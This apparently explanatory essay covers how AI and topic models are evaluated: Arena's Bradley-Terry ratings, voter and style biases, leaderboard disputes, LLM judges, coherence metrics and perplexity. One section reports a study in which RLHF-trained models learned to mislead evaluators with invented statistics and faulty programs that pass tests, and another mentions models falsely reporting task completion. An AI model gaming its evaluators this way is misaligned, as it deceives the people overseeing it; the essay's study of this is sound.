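A model's share of wins is a poor measure of its quality because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that assigns each competitor a single number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths ξ_A and ξ_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B)))

Only the difference between the strengths matters. A computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most probable.

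The published ratings stretch these numbers onto a scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

When two models' ratings differ by 100 points, voters should prefer the higher-rated one in about 64 of every 100 battles, ignoring ties, because 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
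|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 11 | 51.6% |
| 17 | 52.4% |
| 38 | 55.4% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The formula also predicts results for models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their battles. These predictions depend on whether the votes are a fair sample and whether voters' preferences fit a single scale, on which a model that beats B also beats every model weaker than B.

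Every model's rating has a margin of error. Chiang and colleagues rank one model below another only if their intervals don't overlap, so several models can share a place.

### Users' votes and experts' votes

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of battles again without knowing which models had written the answers. Each battle paired GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, with one of two weaker models. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. Users agreed with individual students in 73% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with each other in 79% of cases for one pairing and 90% for the other. The researchers attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

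Much of this agreement could arise by chance, just as two raters of a rare code can agree 90% of the time by habit. Against the weaker model Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the users' votes and 89.4% of one student's. Ignoring ties, two people who voted at those rates without reading anything would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The users and this student agreed 72.8% of the time. In the other three comparisons between users and students, agreement was roughly 5 to 12 percentage points above chance. The check is good evidence that both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo overall, but much weaker evidence that any single user vote was sound.

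### Length and formatting

Long and neatly formatted answers tend to win votes. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, estimated the size of this effect in *Does style matter?* (2024) by adding style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. The term for length is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Similar terms cover headers, bold text and lists.

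Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When the researchers left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for longer answers.

Controlling for style changed the leaderboard rankings below the top two. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

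Part of the length effect may reflect quality rather than bias. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more useful, so removing the effect of length can also remove some real quality. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate bias from quality. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes the site's later extension of the method to emojis and emotional tone.

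### Confident answers and factual errors

Voters can see how long an answer is, but they may have to do some research to find out whether it is true. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well overall ratings reflect factual errors. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them by four language models and the rest from the original datasets. One group of workers on Prolific rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained any of ten types of error:

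- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- going beyond a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual error
- inconsistency with the information in the request
- self-contradiction

The researchers then used the errors to predict the overall ratings. Six of the ten error types had a measurable effect. Refusals lowered the ratings most, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the request had much smaller effects. The other four types were the rarest, so the study provides little evidence of how much people mind them.

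The error labels also had problems. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request. Workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these misplaced answers, even though showing an answer under the wrong request doesn't make it false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a bad first impression and then found errors to match it.

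In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Two further instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 outputs, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported factual errors in these shares of the outputs:

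| Requested tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing. They also checked only about 60 outputs for each instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. The gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers is much too large to explain that way.

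Assertive answers also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. A confident tone may impress raters, or raters may judge answers to be more confident when they are good for other reasons. Workers who had just looked for errors gave overall ratings that correlated more strongly with those errors, so a checklist may shift attention towards accuracy.

### Training a model to win approval

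Developers use human preferences to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings or choices and train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. If people approve of confident errors, this process can make such errors more common.

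In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks that have correct answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

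The team trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
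|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

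Lack of effort does not explain the decline. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, the readers used their full three minutes before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Models trained on true correctness became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the approval-based reward caused the decline, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

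The outputs suggest why evaluators missed the errors. Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and some included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Both models had about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. A stronger model would get more of these questions right, but it might also defend its remaining errors more convincingly, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The risk arises at any model size when evaluators approve answers they cannot properly check.

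### Choosing which version to enter

Before releasing a model, a company can enter several versions in the Arena under false names and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from about two million battles and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March 2025.

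Picking the best of several scores raises a rating partly through luck. If a company enters ten identical models, and chance typically moves each score about 10 points (one standard deviation) from the true value, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Real differences between the versions also raise the rating, because the company keeps the one that voters like most.

Singh and colleagues submitted both identical copies and different versions of a model to the live site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the benefit of submitting multiple versions, but its figures are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and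 about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that even this would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the intervals of the two identical models overlapped. Both objections are sound for gains due to luck, since new votes correct a lucky score and a 17-point gap means an expected win rate of only 52.4%. But new votes will not remove an advantage that comes from selecting or tuning a version to suit the voters.

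Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena was tuned in this way. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

The critics also objected to how Arena distributes its data. Companies can learn from the questions that users put to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the extra data brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500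 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. This objection is fair, though ArenaHard had closely tracked Arena's own rankings.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed and that the policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since many of the critics work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

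Arena's paid evaluation business has grown quickly, bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena has also added a ranking for alignment, which covers whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely reports finishing a task. A voter who only compares two finished answers could easily miss all of these.

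### Two consistent voters who disagree

Even a careful and well-informed voter has to decide what "better" means. Suppose two chatbots summarise the interview about the night bus. Answer A is accurate but dull. Answer B is warm and well organised, but it gives the month of the cut as May when the speaker said March. Out of 10, A deserves 9 for accuracy and 4 for style, while B deserves 6 for accuracy and 9 for style.

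| | Answer A | Answer B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter who weights accuracy 80%, style 20% | 8.0 | 6.6 | A |
| Voter who weights accuracy 20%, style 80% | 5.0 | 8.4 | B |

The voters agree about every property of the two answers and disagree only about which properties matter. Each would vote the same way again. If 60% of the site's visitors resemble the first voter, and the models keep producing answers like these, A's model will lead by about 70 points. If only 40% do, it will trail by about 70. A model's rating therefore depends on who votes as well as on the model, and a change in voters can change the rating of an unchanged model.

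Sometimes no single scale can represent voters' preferences. If three equally large groups of voters rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of all voters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three models the same rating and predicts an even split in every battle, although voters actually split two to one on every pair.

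Asking separate questions about accuracy and style would show where the two bus-summary voters differ. But it would take more of their time, and a voter who hasn't checked the facts can't usefully rate accuracy, however clearly the site words the question.

### What a large number of votes can fix

The best defence of voting is that it measures what people like, which is worth knowing. A company choosing between two assistants for its customers to enjoy using should count a pleasant tone and a clear layout in an assistant's favour. Arena's operators took this view in a reply to their critics, reported by the news site The Decoder, writing that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Visitors also keep asking new questions, so a developer cannot simply train a model on a fixed list of answers.

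Collecting more votes reduces only random error. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and voters who judged by accuracy alone would split evenly. One model sounds more confident, which moves 5% of the votes in its favour, so its true win rate is 55%. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and the result could easily be a tie. With 10,000 votes, the margin falls to about one percentage point, and the leaderboard shows a lead of about 35 Elo points. The extra votes reduce the noise from careless clicks, but they also make the effect of a confident tone look like a well-established difference in quality.

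The average of crowdworkers' judgments can be misleading when they share the same mistakes. When crowdworkers compared GPT-2's stories with human ones, their individual mistakes largely cancelled out, and the average correctly showed which writer was better. But Hosking and colleagues found crowdworkers making the same kind of mistake, which adding more workers with the same habit would not correct.

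### Language models as voters

Language models can judge thousands of answers quickly and cheaply, so researchers increasingly use them in place of human voters. In an early test, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the same battles as the students. It agreed with the users 75.6% of the time and with the students 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as the users agreed with the students. These figures, too, include a great deal of chance agreement.

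In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question the usual practice of validating such judges by correlating their scores with human scores. A high correlation cannot reveal errors in the human scores, and those errors are a large part of why people want a better judge.

Suppose voters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer. They choose the accurate answer in 80 pairs. In the other 20, they choose the inaccurate one because it sounds more confident. A judge that always picks the accurate answer agrees with the voters only 80% of the time, so a researcher who selects judges by agreement would prefer one that copies every vote, including the 20 mistakes.

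Most recent work on judges still relies on their agreement with human raters. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates this agreement from fewer human labels. It first measures how well the judge agrees with other language models on a whole collection of texts. It then draws random samples and selects the one where that agreement is closest to the figure for the whole collection. People label only this sample. The method reduced the number of labels needed by 32.5%, but it still treats the human scores as the ground truth. Statistical tests for replacing a human annotator with a model also start from human labels.

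Even the human standard can change between studies. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers had used SummEval, a popular collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters were given a definition of fluency, compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked language models to rate fluency from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or to choose between two summaries. One set of instructions did not define fluency. A correlation between the human and model scores does not show that they measure the same quality.

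Language models also have their own biases. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which models replaced the criteria in their instructions with their own interpretations and confused qualities such as fluency and relevance with one another. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found no correlation between the preferences of LLM judges and more concrete measures of alignment. Some benchmarks now correct for answer length, much as Arena does for human votes.

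A better test of a judge uses answers that researchers can check independently. Unell and colleagues point to JudgeBench, a benchmark that tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers in subjects that require knowledge. Passing it shows that a judge can detect errors of that kind, which agreement with voters cannot show. But a good score in mathematics or science is weak evidence that the same judge can recognise a moving story or an apt code for an interview.

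## Topic models that predict better but mean less to readers

A researcher with thousands of newspaper articles, too many to read, may use a topic model to propose categories for them. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, sampled 50 studies from outside computer science that had applied topic models to text. In 94% of them, the aim was to discover categories for people to use. But developers long compared topic models by held-out likelihood.

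### Word lists and topic shares

A topic consists of a probability for every word in the vocabulary, but researchers usually print only the most probable words. Chang and colleagues show three topics from a 50-topic model of *New York Times* articles, whose top words include:

- computer, internet, phone, machine
- film, theater, director, stage
- store, sale, advertising, consumer

The lists come without names. A reader might call them "computing", "film and theatre" and "shopping".

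The model also estimates what share of each document belongs to each topic. For an article about downloading films legally, the shares might be 50% computing, 35% film and 10% shopping, with the other 5% spread over the remaining 47 topics. Hoyle and colleagues compare the word lists to a codebook and the shares to the codes assigned to each document, except that one document can belong partly to several codes.

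The model predicts a document's words by combining the two. Suppose the word "film" has a probability of 0.001 in the computing topic, 0.03 in the film topic and 0.002 in the shopping topic. Ignoring the other 47 topics, the chance that any given word in the article is "film" is

P(film) = 0.50 × 0.001 + 0.35 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.002 ≈ 0.011

Held-out likelihood depends only on totals like this one, so a model with accurate totals scores well whether or not readers can make sense of its separate topics.

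### Finding the word that does not belong

Chang and colleagues invented a task called word intrusion to test the topics themselves. A worker sees a topic's five most probable words shuffled with one intruder, and has to pick the word that does not belong. Most people can find "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the topic's own words have nothing in common, workers can only guess.

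One of the topics in the study had the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". A suitable intruder has a low probability in this topic, so that it is unlikely to be about art, but a high probability in another, so that it does not stand out just for being rare. "Legislation" would meet both conditions. The worker might then see

> gallery, legislation, artist, painting, museum, exhibition

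The topic's score, called model precision, is the fraction of workers who find the intruder:

MP = (1/S) × Σₛ 1(iₛ = ω)

Here S is the number of workers, ω is the true intruder and iₛ is the word that worker s chose. The term 1(iₛ = ω) equals 1 if the worker was right and 0 otherwise. If seven of eight workers choose "legislation", the precision is 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing would average 1/6, or about 0.17.

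A real topic about politics did much worse. Its words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, but it belonged to the topic. At most one worker can have found the true intruder, so the topic's precision was 0.125 or lower even though the workers almost all agreed.

An intrusion test has an answer that researchers can check, unlike a rating from 1 to 5. Workers can't raise the score by being generous, and they don't have to decide what a 3 means. Researchers have since adapted these tests to features inside language models.

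### Finding the topic that does not belong

A second task, topic intrusion, tests the shares of each document that the model assigns to topics. The worker reads a document's title and first few sentences, then sees four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document, and the fourth is an intruder drawn at random from the topics with small shares.

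Chang and colleagues scored the answers by topic log odds:

TLO = (1/S) × Σₛ (log θ* − log θₛ)

Here θ* is the true intruder's share of the document and θₛ is the share of the topic worker s chose. A worker who finds the intruder contributes zero, which is normally the best possible score. A wrong choice lowers the score more when the chosen topic has a larger share of the document.

Suppose the intruder for the article about film downloads has a share of 0.1%. Six of eight workers find it, and two choose the shopping topic, which has a 10% share. Each mistake contributes log(0.001/0.10) ≈ −4.6, so the average over all eight workers is about −1.15. If those two workers had chosen computing, which has a 50% share, the average would have been about −1.55.

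In a 50-topic model of Wikipedia, the article "Lindy Hop", about a dance, scored well, but "Book" scored badly because it covers history, science and commerce, and the workers divided it up differently from the model.

### Three models, two collections and eight workers per item

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, which differ in how they estimate a document's topic shares:

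- Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) estimates each document's shares separately, without assuming that any pattern is typical.
- Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most influential topic model, assumes that all documents' shares come from one distribution in which the topics are nearly independent.
- The correlated topic model (CTM) allows for topics that tend to occur together.

They fitted each kind of model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, for a total of 18 models. They removed names of people and places because early trials had required too much general knowledge. Eight Mechanical Turk workers did each ten-item job, and each worker earned $0.07 to $0.15 per job.

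The researchers also held back a fifth of the documents to test the models' predictions. The table gives the average log likelihood of a held-out word, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Collection and number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 50 | −7.321 | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| *New York Times*, 100 | −7.276 | −7.265 | −7.283 |
| *New York Times*, 150 | −7.248 | −7.247 | −7.238 |
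| Wikipedia, 50 | −7.526 | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| Wikipedia, 100 | −7.463 | −7.439 | −7.475 |
| Wikipedia, 150 | −7.427 | −7.387 | −7.436 |

All three kinds of model predicted better with more topics. CTM had the best likelihood in three of the six rows. It was best in five rows on another measure of prediction, how highly a model ranks the words that appear in a document.

CTM did worst with human readers. LDA had the highest precision in most of the word intrusion comparisons, and LDA and pLSI generally beat CTM at topic intrusion. In word intrusion, workers tended to find fewer intruders in the topics of models with better likelihood.

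Models that predicted better did not always mean less to readers. As the number of topics and the likelihood rose, topic log odds got worse for CTM but stayed nearly constant for LDA and pLSI. At 50 topics, LDA had the best likelihood in both collections, so choosing by likelihood would have picked the kind of model that readers generally did best with.

The trend lines are also weak evidence that better prediction causes worse topics. Each is based on three fitted models, and the number of topics changed along with the likelihood. CTM may also have had harder items, because its topics are correlated and a randomly chosen intruder could come from a topic closely related to the one under test. The study does show that a researcher cannot choose a model by likelihood and assume that readers will understand its topics.

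### How a puzzling topic can predict well

Chang and colleagues suggest that topics become less useful to people as they get more fine-grained. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) show how this can happen in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* They fitted LDA to *New York Times* articles and got a topic with the words "bedroom", "room", "bath", "taxes", "year", "market", "listed", "kitchen", "broker" and "weeks". Only 23% of workers found the intruder. The topic comes from the newspaper's property listings, which give the number of bedrooms, the annual taxes and the weeks on the market.

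Suppose a coarse model has no topic for home listings. Its topic about homes gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.02 and "taxes" 0.001, while its topic about public finance gives "bedroom" zero and "taxes" 0.03. A new listing contains both words. An equal mix of the two topics, which is close to the best available, gives "bedroom" 0.01 and "taxes" 0.0155, for a product of about 0.00016. A finer model has a listings topic that gives the two words 0.04 and 0.02, for a product of 0.0008, about five times as high.

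The finer model predicts better because it puts "taxes" and "bedroom" in the same topic, which also puzzles a reader who sees only the list. Capturing any pattern that helps prediction raises a model's likelihood, in topics as in generated text, and this includes the habits of one newspaper's property section. But the listings topic does have a meaning that a regular reader of the paper might recognise, so its low intrusion score partly reflects how much the workers knew.

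### An automatic score for coherence

Paying several people to examine every topic is slow, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. The usual approach is to check how often a topic's top words occur close together in a large reference collection, such as Wikipedia. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, introduced the version that became standard, which uses normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For words a and b,

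NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / (−log P(a, b))

P(a) is the probability that a short stretch of text, often ten words, contains the word a, and P(a, b) is the probability that it contains both a and b. NPMI ranges from −1 to 1, and it is zero when the two words occur together as often as they would by chance.

Suppose "museum" occurs in 1% of the stretches, "painting" in 2%, and both in 0.1%. If the words were unrelated, both would occur in only 0.02%, so they appear together five times as often as expected:

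NPMI = log 5 / (−log 0.001) ≈ 1.61 / 6.91 ≈ 0.23

A topic's score is the average score of all pairs of its top words. If "taxis" is added to the list and occurs with each of the other two words only as often as expected by chance, two of the three pairs score zero and the average falls to 0.08.

Dividing the pointwise mutual information of two words, a and b, by −log P(a, b) corrects a bias towards rare words. Lau and colleagues' raters gave full marks both to a topic with "cell", "hormone" and "insulin" and to one with "city", "county" and "town". On a scale from 0 to 1, the metric scored the first topic 0.61 and the second 0.34 without the correction, and 0.59 and 0.52 with it.

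NPMI seemed to agree with human ratings of topics. Lau and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate the topics from the 2009 study on a three-point scale. When they averaged over all of a model's topics, NPMI correlated with the ratings at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for the *New York Times*, though each correlation was based on only nine fitted models. For single topics, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.74. One worker's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.62 and 0.63, so NPMI predicted the ratings at least as well as a single worker did.

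The two human tests did not fully agree. Across individual topics, ratings and word intrusion had a correlation of only about 0.65. Raters gave 0.94 out of 1 to a topic with the words "business", "company", "corporation", "shareholder" and "loch", overlooking the odd last word. In the intrusion task, people picked "loch", and only a quarter found the true intruder. Raters gave another topic only 0.14, yet everyone found the intruder among "choice", "count", "give", "i.e.", "simply" and "unionist", because a clearly different word is easy to spot even when the others have little in common.

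### Coherence scores that people did not confirm

Once NPMI was available, developers largely stopped asking people to judge topics. A 2021 study by Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models, which use neural networks to find topics. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested the claim systematically with people. Of the papers that reported a coherence score, only 28% clearly identified the reference collection needed to reproduce the score.

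Researchers had validated NPMI only on older models, so Hoyle and colleagues repeated the human tests with newer ones. They compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. For each model and collection, they tried 164 settings and kept the one with the highest NPMI, much as a developer would. Each model produced 50 topics per collection. Prolific workers, paid $15 an hour, rated the topics from 1 to 3 or looked for intruders. At least fifteen workers judged each topic, because Hoyle and colleagues calculated that the eight in the 2009 study were too few to detect realistic differences between models.

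D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI scores and LDA the second highest, with averages of 0.256 and 0.156 on Wikipedia. The human results were much closer. Average ratings for all the models were between 2.5 and 2.8, and workers found roughly 70% to 80% of the intruders. D-VAE did better than LDA on the intrusion task, but LDA received higher ratings.

For single topics, NPMI's correlation with the human scores was between 0.27 and 0.48 with most reference collections. These correlations were statistically significant, so NPMI carries some information about coherence. To test whether it is enough to choose between models, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics from the 150 for a collection and treated them as the output of two models. When NPMI differed significantly between the sets, the human scores failed to confirm the difference in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the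 collections and the human task. This false discovery rate was lowest, at 19%, for a related automatic measure called C_v.

Some of the topics on which NPMI and people differed most suggest why:

| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Average rating (1–3) | Workers who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
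| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, officials | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

Abbreviations from company earnings reports nearly always appear together, so their NPMI is high, although most people would struggle to define them. "City" and "mayor" are related, but they may not often appear within the same ten words, which would lower their NPMI.

### Who counts as a reader

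Crowdworkers may also underrate a good topic because they don't know its vocabulary. In Hoyle and colleagues' study, workers said they knew most of a topic's words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic contained "spore", "basidia", "mycologist" and "hyphae". Workers who knew the words rated it 2.6 on average, compared with 2.1 for those who didn't.

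Excluding the workers who did not know the words raised D-VAE's human scores considerably. The automatic scores were still unreliable after this exclusion, since even the best had a false discovery rate of about one in six.

For *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and recruited philosophy students as judges. Top2Vec, a model that groups documents by similarity, had the highest C_v coherence (0.72 to 0.80), but the students found only 69% of its intruders, the lowest share of all six. BERTopic, another model of this type, had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62), but the students found 90% of its intruders, the highest share. Because the students had relevant training, a lack of specialist knowledge is a less likely explanation for this mismatch, though only five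 students did the task and the margins of error were wide.

Prouteau and colleagues also found that students were slightly worse at spotting the intruder when it was closer in meaning to the topic's words (a correlation of −0.145). Some models therefore had easier items than others, although adjusting for this did not change the ranking. On another task, five other students judged whether a list of words came from one topic or a mixture of two, and Top2Vec did best. Its topics were apparently easy to tell apart, even though intruders in them were hard to find.

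Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, tested topics in a way closer to how researchers use them. They asked four experts to label 390 topics from tweets about Australian politics, then counted how many experts could label each topic and how often their labels agreed. People are poor at predicting their own performance, so asking them to write a label is more informative than asking whether it would be easy. Doogan and Buntine concluded that standard coherence scores may not identify the most suitable model or number of topics for some of these specialised collections.

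Some developers use language models instead of human readers. In *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), GPT-4.1 both rates the topics and looks for the intruders. Researchers can check each answer because they know which word is the intruder. But a language model that can interpret a word like "basidia" may find an intruder that the intended readers would miss, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the topic will make sense to them.

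### Coherent topics attached to the wrong documents

Word intrusion and NPMI test only the word lists. If a model listed the three example topics correctly but assigned 90% of the article about film downloads to the shopping topic, neither score would change. For a researcher who uses topic shares to code documents, as 64% of the studies in the 2022 sample did, that error could matter more than an odd word in a list.

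Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, deliberately built a model with this weakness. It grouped words with similar meanings, such as "river", "creek" and "lake", but gave every document nearly equal shares of all 100 topics. They compared it with established models on Associated Press news articles by giving Mechanical Turk workers a topic intrusion task, in which guessing would find the intruder 25% of the time.

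| Model | NPMI | Workers who found the intruding topic | Topic log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.16 | 84% | −0.78 |
| CTM | 0.07 | 64% | −1.04 |
| A neural topic model | 0.10 | 26% | −7.16 |
| Word groups with nearly equal shares | 0.18 | 39% | −0.12 |

The artificial model had the best NPMI, although workers often could not identify the intruder, the topic that did not belong to a document. It also had the best topic log odds, because of a flaw in the formula. If every topic makes up about 1% of a document, the intruder's share is almost the same as that of any topic a worker picks by mistake. With shares of 0.95% and 1.05%, for example, a mistake contributes only log(0.0095/0.0105) ≈ −0.10. Bhatia and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the fraction of workers who found the intruder, as in word intrusion.

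In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle and colleagues instead evaluated each model as a coder that assigns documents to categories. They used the topic with the largest share of a document as its code, then compared the resulting groups of documents with labels that people had assigned. They also ran each model repeatedly with different settings to see whether the same topics came back. The four neural models they tested matched the human labels less closely than LDA did, and their topics were less consistent across runs. In LDA's runs on Wikipedia, a weather topic kept the words "storm", "tropical" and "hurricane", while in some runs of D-VAE the closest topic had words like "convection", "landfall" and "shear".

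Comparing topics with human labels requires documents that people have already coded. *ProxAnn* (2025) is a more recent method for testing which documents belong to a topic.

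## Likelihood and the quality of generated text

As with topic models, a language model may predict human writing well but produce poor output, or the reverse. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows this with an argument that needs no raters. The paper is about images, but the argument also applies to text.

### Noise with a good perplexity

Take a good language model, p, and a useless one, q, which picks every word at random. Now build a third model that makes one random choice before each document. In 99% of cases q writes the whole document, and in 1% of cases p does. The probability of a document x under this mixture is

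0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)

This is at least 0.01 × p(x), so the mixture's log-likelihood is at least

ln p(x) − ln 100 ≈ ln p(x) − 4.6

The mixture loses at most 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per document, however long the document is. If the good model has a perplexity of 20 on documents of 1,000 tokens, the mixture's perplexity is at most

20 × 100^(1/1000) ≈ 20.1

By perplexity the two models are almost equal, yet 99 of every 100 documents from the mixture are worthless.

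The mixture predicts well because it can use the words it has already seen. Suppose q gives each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary a probability of 1/50,000, while p gives a typical word of human text a probability of 1/20. Such a word is 2,500 times as likely under p as under q. The odds that the text came from p therefore rise from 1 to 99 to about 25 to 1 after one word, and exceed 60,000 to 1 after two. The mixture loses nearly all of the 4.6 nats on the first word. For the same reason, it would continue a human-written opening about as well as p. Theis and his co-authors make a similar point about filling in missing parts of an image, and conclude that researchers should test a model on the task they want it for.

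The bound is loose for short texts. For replies of 10 tokens, it would let perplexity rise from 20 to about 32.

Suppose a model always writes "The last bus had gone, so she walked home." A reader who sees one output may think it is perfectly good. But the model gives every other text zero probability, so its perplexity on human writing is infinite. Mixing in 1% of the good model again brings the perplexity down to at most 20.1, though the same sentence still makes up 99% of the output.

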